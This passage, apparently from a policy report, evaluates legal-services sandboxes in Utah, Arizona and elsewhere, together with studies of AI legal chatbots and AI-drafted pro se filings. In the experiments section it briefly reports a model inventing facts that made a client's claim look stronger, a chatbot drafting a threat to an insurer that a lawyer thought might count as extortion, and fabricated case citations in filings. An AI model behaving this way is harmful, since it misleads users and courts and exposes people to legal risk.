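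Laypeople may also prefer AI advice to a lawyer's. In two experiments in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than from lawyers. The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but used more complex language. An AI service could therefore score well with clients before anyone had checked its work, since willingness to act on advice doesn't show whether the advice is better.

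Few people seem to do much to check legal advice from AI themselves. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (*Credible, Not Always Correct*, 2026) studied how Reddit users verify such advice and found that only a minority compared answers from several models. Some acted on advice simply because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

The court's required question about recommending the provider mainly measures clients' confidence in the provider. Questions about facts would be more useful. For example, six months after using an eviction service, a tenant could report whether the court accepted their answer and whether they still lived in the same home.

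### Putting a price on the benefits

In a social return on investment analysis published in May 2026, Cornett and Bednarz estimated that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 of value for every dollar invested from August 2020 to July 2023. This kind of analysis divides the money value of a programme's benefits by its cost.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Office | $1,121,280 | $1,121,280 |
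| Time of justices, court staff and committee volunteers | $148,497 | $412,633 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,269,777** | **$1,533,913** |
| Lawyers' fees that clients avoided | $963,072 | $1,191,680 |
| Other costs that clients avoided | $317,952 | $742,348 |
| Court time | $204,002 | $681,733 |
| **Total benefit** | **$1,485,026** | **$2,615,761** |
| **Benefit per dollar** | **$1.17** | **$1.71** |

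The largest benefit is the saving on lawyers' fees. A national survey published in 2021 found that people took their most serious legal problem to a lawyer about 23% of the time. Cornett and Bednarz lowered this to 18% to 20% because people are less likely to hire a lawyer for a smaller problem. They applied these percentages to the sandbox's 60,798 services and estimated that 10,944 to 12,160 of them had replaced a lawyer. They assumed that each of these services saved the client one hour of a lawyer's time, at $250 to $260, and cost $162, the sandbox average. The client therefore saved $88 to $98 per service.

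Cornett and Bednarz assumed that the other 80% to 82% of clients would have represented themselves. Of these, 36% to 41% would have suffered some ill effect from their legal problem, and the sandbox spared each of them $46 to $92 in costs such as missed work, childcare and travel. Cornett and Bednarz found little data on such costs, so they used 0.05% and 0.1% of Utah's median household income, percentages that seemed cautious. The lower amount is a little less than a day's pay at the minimum wage.

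For court time, they estimated that 7,296 to 9,643 clients had problems that might otherwise have brought them to court without a lawyer. That was 1.7% to 2.9% of Utah's civil and family filings. They then worked out how much time judges, court staff and staff attorneys would normally spend on that share of cases, and valued that time using the pay for those jobs.

This last step contains a serious mistake. Cornett and Bednarz say the figure is the value of court time associated with these cases, not an estimate of what the courts saved. Yet they add all of it to the benefits, as if the sandbox had reduced that time to zero.

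The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each service replaced one hour of a lawyer's work. Cornett and Bednarz call this cautious because many services would take a lawyer longer. A custody dispute probably would, but business matters made up 40% of sandbox services by March 2023, and a lawyer might finish a simple company filing in less than an hour.

Their range is also too narrow, because they divided the low benefit by the low cost and the high benefit by the high cost. The benefit and cost estimates aren't linked, so the low benefit could equally well go with the high cost. The next table recalculates the ratio, changing one thing at a time.

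| Change to the calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.17 | $1.71 |
| Low benefit with high cost, and the reverse | $0.97 | $2.06 |
| No saving in court time | $1.01 | $1.26 |
| Each service replaces 45 minutes of a lawyer's work | $0.63 | $1.19 |
| Each service replaces two hours of a lawyer's work | $3.32 | $3.77 |

A change of 15 minutes in an assumption that nobody has tested can thus turn a gain into a loss.

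An even bigger problem is how the analysis treats clients who would not have hired a lawyer. They also paid for sandbox services, about $8 million in total at the average price of $162. The analysis counts what other clients saved on lawyers, but it omits both what these clients spent and the value of what they received, such as a will or a successful defence to a lawsuit. Their spending is the largest cost to clients, and what they received may well be the largest benefit. The analysis also makes no deduction for bad advice.

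Some of the counted benefits might have occurred without the sandbox. Lawyers, their employees, or document software with a lawyer involved had delivered 84% of the services by July 2023. Some providers were existing law firms that needed a waiver only to take on outside owners. Their clients might have used the same firms at similar prices anyway, but the calculation assumes they would have gone to another lawyer or represented themselves.

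Cornett and Bednarz reasonably describe their results as plausible estimates, but they also call them "indicative of success". The results are too sensitive to untested assumptions to indicate whether the sandbox succeeded or failed.

### Did more people get legal help?

When IAALS announced the analysis, it wrote that the sandbox had generated "measurable social and economic value". Three months earlier, the reform committee's group on Rule 5.4 had written in an interim memo to the Utah Supreme Court (2026) that no alternative business structure (a business with nonlawyer owners) had "demonstrated a measurable impact on access to justice". The group also knew of no published figures from Arizona showing such an effect.

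The two statements cover different providers, since the sandbox also included nonprofits that used trained nonlawyers. The 2022 Stanford study, as LawNext summarized it, found that waivers of the rules on unauthorized practice seemed critical for reaching people with lower incomes. A law firm that only takes on an investor doesn't need such a waiver. The sandbox may therefore have helped some poorer Utahns even if investor-owned firms did not.

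Neither side had a direct measurement. IAALS based its figure on assumptions about what clients would otherwise have done. The Rule 5.4 group was right that nobody had demonstrated an effect, but the sandbox could hardly have done so, because providers did not report clients' incomes and nobody tracked similar people who went without the services.

Court records could have filled part of this gap. A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who does not respond to a lawsuit. If a new service helped people defend themselves, more of them should have filed answers and fewer should have lost by default. Utah could have looked for this change in medical-debt cases after the sandbox approved two nonprofit programmes to advise defendants.

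### Experiments with AI legal help

The sandbox never ran a controlled test of a service. Researchers elsewhere have since tested some of the steps by which AI might help someone with a legal problem, starting with how people describe the problem.

*LexPilot* (2026) reports an experiment with eight law students and eight students without legal training. Each read the claims and facts of a real civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the person suing. The students without legal training were worse at picking out the crucial facts. Sixteen students are too few to estimate how often this happens. People living through a dispute will remember it better than someone who has just read about it, but they may still not know which facts matter legally.

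*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that standard tests of legal AI give the model a well-formed legal question. Someone without a lawyer may supply an incomplete story, so a high score may be weak evidence that the model will help that person.

An AI system can ask for missing facts and still use them incorrectly. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in conversations with simulated clients. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 drew out 95% of the relevant facts but resolved none of the legal issues, because it took the wrong legal route. In another case, the client said little, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that made the client's claim look stronger. These two conversations were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

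In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues took 65 court cases in which judges had found that a nonlawyer practised law. They rewrote the facts as requests from the person who had needed help and put them to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By their count, 58.4% of the replies contained legal advice of a kind that courts reserve for lawyers.

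Escher and colleagues then gave four lawyers ten conversations each, in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. The lawyers found serious problems in all three areas:

- In personal injury cases, chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. Clients tend to mention broken bones and overlook less obvious harm.
- When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested bankruptcy or other ways to halt it. They did not first find out whether the person could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.
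- In immigration cases, chatbots listed documents that were not enough for a complete application, which the authorities might then reject or deny.
- One chatbot drafted a threat to report an insurer to its regulator, which the reviewing lawyer thought might count as extortion.

Some of these mistakes came from old or small models, but the foreclosure criticism also applied to the recent models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The lawyers also saw some good points, such as lists of places to get help. They knew they were reading chatbots' work, and they judged it by the standards of legal practice. Utah instead compared services with the help people could otherwise get, which for many was none. The review is therefore good evidence of how chatbots fail, but not of whether people would be better off without them.

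The lawyers in the review could notice missing questions because they read the conversations. A Utah auditor who saw only a finished eviction answer might find it well written and never learn that the program had not asked about the broken heating.

For *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), legal experts compared several chatbots by scoring them on Indian consumer complaints. The developers' own chatbot scored highest on helpfulness and brevity and was about as accurate as larger general models. The comparison did not include people handling their complaints alone.

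A public launch without a comparison group cannot fill this gap either. In May and June 2023, Frank Bold, a Czech organization that offers legal help to the public, let people ask GPT-4 questions online. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) reports that Frank Bold changed both the model version and the way the system found relevant legal texts during the trial. Such changes are sensible in an early experiment, but they make it hard to know which version produced a given result.

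The clearest benefit comes from a test on court reviewers rather than the public. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks whether a request for a default judgment meets the legal requirements and cites the documents behind its findings. They compared people using the tool with people working unaided, a comparison that Utah lacked. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching through many documents, where the tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The tool's users were experts who could check its citations, which a tenant using a chatbot alone may not be able to do.

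### A trial that could have answered Utah's question

In 2024 the court described the sandbox as a test of whether new regulation "can increase access to legal services without increasing consumer harm". To test this, Utah needed to know what happened to similar people who were not offered a sandbox service.

A provider could have started by testing its software on invented cases before it had any clients. Volunteers without legal training would each read the facts of an eviction, as in the *LexPilot* experiment, and try to choose a defence. Half would be randomly assigned to use the software and half to use the court's ordinary self-help guide. Lawyers would mark the answers without knowing which group they came from. If 20% of people using the guide chose wrongly and the software reduced this to 5%, about 75 volunteers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

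The test would be more realistic if it also used real conversations. In a British survey described in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. The researchers invited those 233 people to share their chats. A regulator could give the opening messages from such chats to a new program and check whether it asks for the missing facts.

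Software that passed could then go into a randomized trial with real cases. A trial in Los Angeles offers a model, although it does not test AI. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is the registered plan for the trial, which covers about 20,000 eviction cases. The last digit of the case number determines what each tenant receives: the current court notice or a redesigned one, with or without links to case documents and an online filing tool, and with or without text reminders. The court clerk assigns the numbers in order, so neither the tenant nor the researchers can choose a group. Court records then show whether the tenant filed an answer, lost by default or found a lawyer.

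Utah could have done the same with its nearly 22,000 medical-debt lawsuits a year. Defendants whose case numbers ended in 0 to 4 would have received the court's usual information and an offer of free help from a sandbox provider. The others would have received only the usual information but could still have sought help anywhere. Nobody would have lost existing help, and a lottery would have been a fair way to choose if the provider could not serve everyone.

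The analysis would have to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who accepted would be misleading, because people who accept help may be more organized or more worried than those who ignore it. Including the people who ignore the offer dilutes its effect, which makes the effect harder to detect. With about 10,000 cases in each group, Bernal and Caspi expect to detect a change of 1.9 percentage points in the share of tenants who file an answer. If one tenant in ten accepted the offer, the service would have to raise the filing rate among those users by about 19 percentage points to produce a change that large.

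A higher filing rate would not prove that the answers were good. Lawyers would also need to read random samples of answers from both groups without knowing which defendants had received the offer. Researchers would have to follow the service's users to look for rare harm. If 1,000 users had no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% by the rule of three, compared with 14% if an audit of 20 files found none.

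This design would show whether a service helped, but not whether the rule change had brought new services to Utah, since a provider might have found a lawful way to operate without a waiver. The state would still need admission records and interviews with companies to judge the effect of the rule change. But the trial would have tested whether clients were more likely to get help and whether the help avoided leaving them worse off, the two claims that mattered most to them.

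Researchers and the Los Angeles County court will run tests of this kind in real court settings, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). They will evaluate the default-judgment tool and an AI system that directs people to suitable legal help. More than half of the county's tenants facing eviction in 2023 never filed an answer. The grant lasts up to three years, so the results may arrive after Utah's sandbox closes.

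## Results in Arizona, Washington State and Canada

Utah ran no trial with a comparison group, so the next best evidence comes from places that changed different rules. The Arizona Supreme Court voted to abolish Rule 5.4 on 27 August 2020, two weeks after Utah's sandbox opened. The change let nonlawyers own legal businesses but did not let those businesses give advice through unlicensed people or software. Washington State, Ontario and British Columbia have since started their own programmes, but far less is known about their results.

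### What an Arizona licence permits

An Arizona licence lets a nonlawyer-owned business (an alternative business structure, or ABS) employ lawyers and sell their services, but the business itself still cannot practise law. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state did not change its definition of law practice, and only individuals authorized to practise may provide legal services within an ABS. Software is not an individual, so the licence does not expand what it may legally do.

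In Arizona, the imaginary company with eviction software could sell shares to investors, hire lawyers and keep part of their fees, but it could not do what it most needed, which was to let the program advise tenants by itself. LegalZoom used the licence similarly, to add lawyers' services to its existing document business. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, opened an Arizona law firm in 2025 that offers business clients legal services supported by AI.

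An ABS licence must be renewed every two years, but the programme has no closing date, so successful firms can keep operating indefinitely, which Utah has never offered its providers. Arizona also requires less of applicants than Utah does. Under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025), an applicant must show that its licence would serve at least one of five purposes. One is improving access to legal services, but raising investment capital is also enough on its own. A firm can also qualify by giving shares to its managers, to lawyers' relatives or to employees with at least ten years' service.

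### Who took the licences

Growth was slow at first. Austin Lawyer reports 32 applications and 15 approvals in the first full year, and 72 licensed businesses by May 2024. There were 114 active licensees at the end of 2024 and 136 by April 2025. A year later the state had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026), though some of those businesses may have given up their licences.

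Most of Arizona's licensees are law firms. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) sorts the 51 businesses licensed in 2024 by their main activity. Legal services were the main business of 47, and the other four were companies from outside the legal field. None was a nonprofit, although the committee has a category for them. The court rejected no applicants that year.

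The same report lists 15 areas of work, including family law, immigration and debt, but not how many firms work in each. Stanford's researchers found that licensees are increasingly concentrated in personal injury and mass torts, which are large groups of claims against the same defendant, usually over a harmful product. Litigation Finance Insider's *Private Equity Flows Into Arizona to Run National Tort Firms* attributes about a fifth of all approved applications to private equity or to litigation funders, which pay for lawsuits in exchange for a share of the winnings.

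This is roughly what one would expect from the economics. A lawyer who takes a third of a $60,000 injury settlement earns $20,000, and the client pays nothing in advance. A tenant who defeats an eviction wins no money to share with a lawyer and may struggle to pay $200. An investor who can buy into any kind of law firm therefore has an obvious reason to choose one that handles injury cases.

In *Crossing the Rubicon*, Parikh (2025) thinks the traditional worry that outside owners will come between lawyers and clients is legitimate but too narrow. He expects private equity firms to assemble whole mass-tort operations by buying law firms, the marketers who find claimants and the aggregators who bundle their claims. An owner that earned money at every stage could then profit from signing up claimants even if their claims were weak. His argument is mainly a forecast, but the licensing figures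 are consistent with its first step.

### A lawyer inside the firm

Arizona relies on each licensee to police itself. Every ABS must have a compliance lawyer, an active member of the Arizona bar with real authority in the business. The December 2025 rules require that lawyer to:

- supervise the firm "independently and actively", and make sure that its lawyers and owners follow the professional rules
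- report substantial breaches promptly to the state bar
- audit the firm's policies and procedures twice a year, and keep a written report of each audit

A firm's compliance lawyer cannot have been disbarred or suspended in the past ten years, or reprimanded in the past five, and may serve no more than three firms. By the end of 2025, the Arizona Supreme Court required all compliance lawyers to carry out audits, which had earlier been a special condition in at least one case. The court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of KPMG Law US, LLC* (2025) records that in January 2025 the licensing committee recommended KPMG's firm on condition that its compliance lawyer carry out such audits.

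Arizona's audits differ a good deal from Utah's. In Utah, two outside lawyers read client files without knowing whose they are. In Arizona, an insider reviews the firm's policies, and the report stays with the firm unless it contains something that must be reported to the bar. If a firm had an excellent written policy on vetting claims but ignored it, the compliance lawyer might notice, but would then have to report the business that pays them.

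The arrangement saves the regulator money. At the end of 2024 the programme had a manager, an investigator and a specialist, with part-time help and an outside company to clear a backlog of 79 applications. Even so, in *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), the Rule 5.4 group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform judged Arizona's model resource-intensive and thought that compliance lawyers "seemingly" did some of the work.

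The December rules loosened control in one respect. Arizona runs background checks on people who can make decisions for a firm and on those who own a large enough share. The court raised that share from 10% to 25%, although the state bar's guide still gives the old figure. A passive investor with a 20% stake is therefore no longer checked. Utah, by contrast, checks everyone who controls or finances a provider.

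### Two pictures of harm

By May 2025, the Arizona bar had received only 24 charges, or allegations of wrongdoing, in more than four years of licensing, according to IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.* (2025). Seven concerned communication with clients, four alleged dishonesty, fraud or misrepresentation, one concerned diligence, and one concerned dropping a client. The nature of the other 11, nearly half the total, was not defined.

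The charges led to formal complaints against two firms and two compliance lawyers. One firm received a reprimand and probation over its fee agreements and advertising. The bar put the other on probation and sent it for help managing its office, because it had been slow to handle cases and answer clients, had supervised staff poorly and needed to avoid unauthorized practice. Both compliance lawyers received reprimands.

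IAALS concluded that the new businesses had not led to an increase in consumer harm, but its figures don't establish that. Arizona had 25,820 active lawyers in 2023 and received 2,797 charges against them, or about 11 for every 100 lawyers. The published counts of licensees suggest that ABSs had accumulated somewhat over 200 licence-years by May 2025, a rate of about 11 charges per 100 licence-years. The similarity is very weak evidence that harm didn't increase, because an ABS may employ one lawyer or fifty, and a client angry with one of its lawyers may have filed the charge against that lawyer instead of the firm. IAALS also warns against comparing ABSs and lawyers directly.

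In February 2026 *The Arizona Republic* reported much worse results. Its reporter Laura Gersony interviewed clients, read court records and examined how the businesses operated. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarizes the series. More than a dozen licensees, about a tenth of the total, were accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Alabama prosecutors were investigating one firm's connection to what they called a deceptive scheme that "commoditized" car accident victims. A Texas woman settled with another firm she had accused of illegal automated calls and texts. A federal judge in California accused a third firm of luring authors out of a class-action settlement under misleading conditions.

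At least half the licensees did business in other states, and only about one in ten emphasized Arizona in its marketing. Some worked more like call centres, finding clients through advertising and passing them to lawyers elsewhere. This helps explain why the official record contains so little. A crash victim in Alabama who has been badly treated is unlikely to know that the firm holds an Arizona licence, and may complain to the Alabama bar, sue, or go to a prosecutor. Any of these actions could be missing from Arizona's count of charges.

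Gersony also found that several members of the committee advising the court on licences earned money counselling applicants. An ethics expert told her they should step down. Ann Timmer, the state's chief justice, defended the programme and rejected the idea that the court should do more to police licensees, saying, "We don't have the capacity to do that."

Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had yet to see data showing that ABS firms harmed clients more often than other firms did. Her objection is fair, because reporters look for bad cases, the accusations are mostly unproven, and ordinary injury firms also advertise aggressively. But the reassuring claims lack good data too. Knowlton said her team had relied on published disciplinary orders in Arizona, and an absence of orders is weak evidence of safety when the chief justice doubts that the programme can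 monitor firms all the time.

### Arizona tightens its rules

The Arizona Supreme Court acted within weeks of the investigation. Its *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), dated 18 March, requires that a licence benefit people in Arizona "at least in part" and that the firm's lawyers do some legal work themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) describes the second requirement as a limit on firms that only make referrals. Neither rule sets a minimum, so a national call centre that handled a few Phoenix cases might satisfy both.

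Early decisions suggest that the court means to apply them seriously. In June 2026 a divided committee recommended licensing DMX Partners. The dissenters objected that the business had little connection to Arizona and would do little for access. The Arizona Supreme Court agreed with the dissenters in *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (2026), finding that the firm had not shown a sufficient link to the state. Earlier that year, the court had also refused a licence to another firm, Scout Law Group, on the committee's advice.

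Arizona's experiment affected states that had not agreed to take part, and some of them responded with restrictions before its outcome was known. California banned fee-sharing with nonlawyer-owned firms from January 2026, and Florida, Maryland and Texas have also restricted their lawyers' dealings with such firms. Utah had a milder version of the problem, with national companies using its sandbox to promote themselves. Software could spread across state lines much more easily than law firms from either state did.

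### The Stanford comparison

The 2022 edition of *Legal Innovation After Reform* is the main attempt to learn from the difference between Utah and Arizona. David Freeman Engstrom, Lucy Ricca and two law students read the applications, authorizations and public materials of all 57 businesses approved in the two states by 30 June 2022. They also interviewed 37 providers, 18 in the two states and the rest in England and Wales, where similar reforms are older. A class helped with the study and did most of the interviews.

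The 57 businesses fell unevenly into the study's five types:

| Type | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Law firms taking on nonlawyer owners or capital, or changing their service | 35% |
| Existing legal companies with nonlawyer owners | 35% |
| Companies from other industries | 18% |
| Platforms matching clients with lawyers | 3 businesses, all in Utah |
| Businesses using nonlawyers or software to practise law | The remainder, about 4, all in Utah |

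The last row understates how much of this work Utah allowed, because each business appears in only one category. The study found separately that a third of Utah's providers, or about 13, used nonlawyers or technology to practise law, while none of Arizona's did. Most of the 13 must therefore appear in other rows, as law firms or legal companies that added a cheaper service without a lawyer.

Of all 57 businesses in the two states, 61% described a technological innovation. More than half of these innovations were public-facing tools that did not involve practising law, such as systems for connecting clients with lawyers. Counting every firm with new technology as a test of AI legal help would therefore greatly overstate the number of such tests.

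The study's most important finding was that only Utah had providers that reported mainly serving people on low incomes, and all of them were nonprofits. Arizona's licensees mostly served middle-income people and small businesses. The researchers concluded that states wanting to reach the poor should relax both rules, since relaxing the ownership rule alone was less likely to work.

The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the result follows partly from the design of the two programmes. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so permission to sell shares is of little use to it. It needs permission for trained staff to give advice without a law licence, which only Utah's programme offered.

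The comparison also omits some of Arizona's work with poorer people. A different unit of the court's administration runs Arizona's separate programmes for trained nonlawyers, including advocates who help with housing and domestic violence. Utah put services of this kind inside its sandbox. The study deliberately left out licences for individual nonlawyers, with a warning that the parallel programmes might affect its findings. Innovation for Justice, which trained nonlawyers under Utah's sandbox, also worked on an Arizona programme. The apparent difference between the two states is therefore partly a matter of how each classifies the same activity. The policy lesson still holds, because Arizona's advocates also needed an exception to the rules on who may give legal advice.

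Finally, the study relied on what businesses said they would do. Nobody checked their clients' incomes.

Ricca and Knowlton both had ties to the reforms. Ricca had run Utah's Innovation Office, and Knowlton, who joined for the 2025 update, had earlier worked at IAALS. Their conclusion favours the kind of reform that both organizations had promoted. They disclosed these ties, which matter more for the judgements about harm than for the finding about poor clients, because that finding rests on a count of nonprofits that is easy to check.

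The 2025 update from Stanford Law School supports that finding, and the list of Arizona's 2024 licensees, all of them businesses, is consistent with it. Arizona's programme grew about sevenfold between 2022 and 2025, while Utah's shrank. The update now lists private equity, the concentration in injury law and the oversight of generative AI as open problems.

The claim about harm has held up worst. Arizona's record of no complaints in 2022 covered only 19 licensees, most of them new. Utah's total had risen to just 20 complaints by April 2025, over a year after the January 2024 figures that IAALS used in its evaluation. The two states' official records still look similar, but only Arizona's has faced a long newspaper investigation. Nobody knows what an equally thorough search among former clients in Utah would find.

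### Washington State and Canada

Washington's pilot is too new to have produced conclusive results. The state's Supreme Court has approved a trial of nonlawyer ownership, according to The Washington Times, but IAALS still listed it among programmes under development in May 2025, so it can have produced at most about a year and a half of results. IAALS urged Washington, Minnesota and Indiana to decide at the outset how to find out whom the new businesses served and what those clients would otherwise have done, two questions that Utah and Arizona cannot answer. Washington has already closed one earlier experiment, a programme that began licensing trained nonlawyers in 2015. A similar programme that Utah started in 2019 continues.

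In Canada, professional bodies called law societies regulate lawyers, while state supreme courts do this in the American programmes. The Law Society of Ontario opened its Access to Innovation programme in 2021 for providers that deliver legal services through technology. In principle, it is a better test of software than Utah's sandbox, because its figures don't include law firms that only want an investor. Ontario also has more than four times Utah's population, which should make it more attractive to companies that need a large market.

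British Columbia's sandbox, which opened at the end of 2020, lets applicants propose services that the rules would otherwise forbid. If the law society approves a proposal, it promises in writing not to take action against the applicant. IAALS's *Unlocking Legal Regulation*, an index of reforms and evaluations, lists the sandbox as the province's route for allied legal professionals, who are non-lawyers trained and permitted to advise on certain kinds of case. The sandbox is therefore more comparable to Utah's medical-debt advisers than to Utah's software companies.

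The index includes a 2024 update on the Ontario programme but no outside evaluation of either Canadian programme. It lists outside evaluations only for Utah's sandbox. Utah's record may therefore dominate the debate because researchers studied it, not because its results were better or worse than those elsewhere.

| Programme | What it permits | Status | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Nonlawyer ownership, and legal work by nonlawyers or software | Ends in August 2027 | 11 providers and 20 complaints to date in April 2025; two sets of outside evaluators |
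| Arizona | Nonlawyer ownership, with authorized individuals doing the legal work | No end date; licences renewed every two years | 136 licensees in April 2025; 24 charges by May 2025; more than a dozen firms accused in the 2026 investigation |
| Washington State | Nonlawyer ownership | Pilot, still under development in May 2025 | Too early |
| Ontario | Legal services delivered through technology | Open since 2021 | A 2024 programme update; no outside evaluation in IAALS's index |
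| British Columbia | Services otherwise forbidden, including advice from trained nonlawyers | Open since 2020 | No outside evaluation in IAALS's index |

### What the comparison can show

Comparing programmes is most useful for learning which kinds of businesses enter the market. Utah and Arizona both let investors own stakes in law firms, and in both states most of the businesses that responded used lawyers to do fairly ordinary legal work. Because the two states had different regulators and entry rules, Utah's paperwork is unlikely to be the only cause. A third state that changed only its ownership rule should expect similar businesses rather than autonomous legal software.

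Arizona's and Utah's results are not independent, because businesses can choose between the two states. The 51 firms that Arizona licensed in 2024 had applied between November 2022 and May 2024, and Utah accepted no new applications for much of that period. Some of Arizona's growth may therefore have come from companies that would have preferred Utah, or would have applied to both states, as Rasa did.

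Utah's 20 complaints and Arizona's 24 charges are nearly useless for ranking the programmes by safety. Complaints and charges differ here in the same way as sandbox complaints and ordinary bar complaints. Arizona's annual report also doesn't give the number of clients or services, so the rate of charges can't be calculated.

Regulators in Utah and Ontario could compare legal software more fairly than they can compare law firms, since they cannot give two firms the same clients. They could test any program on the same set of invented cases, changing only the details of local law, and publish how often it failed.

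## AI legal help offered without a trial

General chatbots such as ChatGPT reached people with legal problems without a sandbox trial. Their makers did not ask any legal regulator for permission, so the evidence about their use comes from surveys, court records and lawsuits instead of monthly reports to a regulator.

### How many people use chatbots for legal problems

In the British survey that JUSTICE described, about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. The most detailed American evidence comes from federal lawsuits filed *pro se*, or without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives figures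 of 3.5% for 2024 and 10.5% for 2025. If the sample was spread evenly over its eight years, it had about 200 complaints per year, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored complaints on three features that are common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. After subtracting the share of older complaints that scored just as high, it estimated that 9.8% of the complaints filed between ChatGPT's release and September 2025 looked AI-written. That is about twice the average of Shah and Levy's figures for 2023 to 2025. The two studies used different methods and covered different kinds of case, but both found a steep rise.

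Cohen-Sasson's counts imply that by the summer of 2025, people without lawyers were filing about 8,400 federal civil cases a quarter. If 18% of such complaints now contain AI text, federal courts receive about 1,500 complaints with AI text each quarter. State and local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation and are easier to use, so the national total is probably far larger. By contrast, Utah's sandbox never delivered a service through software working without a lawyer.

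Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable, and that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text. Shah and Levy's own data partly address this objection, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 in their sample. Detectors also miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, which would make the true share higher than 18%. A greater limitation is that detectors can't show whether someone got advice from AI. They miss people who ask a chatbot whether to sue and then write the complaint alone, and they count people who only wanted help with grammar.

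The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. Georgetown Law suggests economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement as other causes, and points out that the share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when chatbots could not have been the cause. Hardship probably explains part of the recent rise too. But people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, while Cohen-Sasson counted plaintiffs. The share of these plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42% to 36%, although the number with waivers rose by about 30% because the total grew so much. Neither study claims to prove that AI caused the increase.

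### What happened to their cases

MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Shah and Levy's figures for how these cases ended. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI tools became common and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and people without lawyers won fewer than 1% of cases in both periods.

More people can receive settlements even when the settlement rate is stable. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs' filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. At MLex's percentages, that increase would produce roughly 650 more settlements and about 1,550 more dismissals a quarter. Cases with lawyers fell by only 3%, so most of the new filers had probably not given up a lawyer to use a chatbot. Some of the extra settlements may have gone to people who would otherwise have received nothing, but neither study shows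 how much the settlements were worth, and filing a federal case costs $405. Cohen-Sasson also argues that a hearing has value even for people who lose.

Among finished cases that did not use a standard court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. The difference in win rates was too small, and the wins too few, to support a conclusion.

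The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because AI may have enabled more people with weak claims to sue. Suppose 100 people would have sued without AI, and judges would have dismissed 54 of their cases. With AI drafting, judges dismiss only 50 of them. But AI also enables another 50 people with weaker claims to sue, and judges dismiss 42 of those cases. The overall dismissal rate rises from 54% to 61%, even though AI reduced dismissals among the first 100 people.

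Timing may also account for part of the gap. AI-written complaints are more common among recent cases, and a study of finished cases includes recent ones only if they ended quickly, which often means they were dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending. To address this problem, Shah and Levy compared only cases with equal time to finish, and found little change in the quality of cases from people without lawyers.

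One advantage of court records over Utah's complaint records is that they include people who never noticed a mistake. But they leave out anyone who asked a chatbot and then didn't sue. That group may include the people a chatbot helped most, by talking them out of a hopeless claim, as well as those it harmed most, by talking them out of one that could have succeeded.

The new cases also take up other people's time. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions and orders, in the first 180 days of cases involving people without lawyers. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before AI. Much of that growth came from the larger number of cases, but courts and opponents still have to deal with the entries.

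### Invented citations

AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Those figures do not show whether the cited cases exist. In a 2025 decision, *Benjamin v. Costco*, a federal judge in New York wrote that an "epidemic of citing fake cases has continued unabated." Judges are well placed to notice fake citations, but they can count only the ones that somebody catches, which does not show how common fake citations are.

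The rate of citations to nonexistent cases would be fairly easy to measure, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation. A court could check every citation in a random sample of 300 complaints and publish the result. It would be harder to check whether a real case supports the filer's point, and that kind of mistake may do more damage because it is easier to overlook.

### DoNotPay

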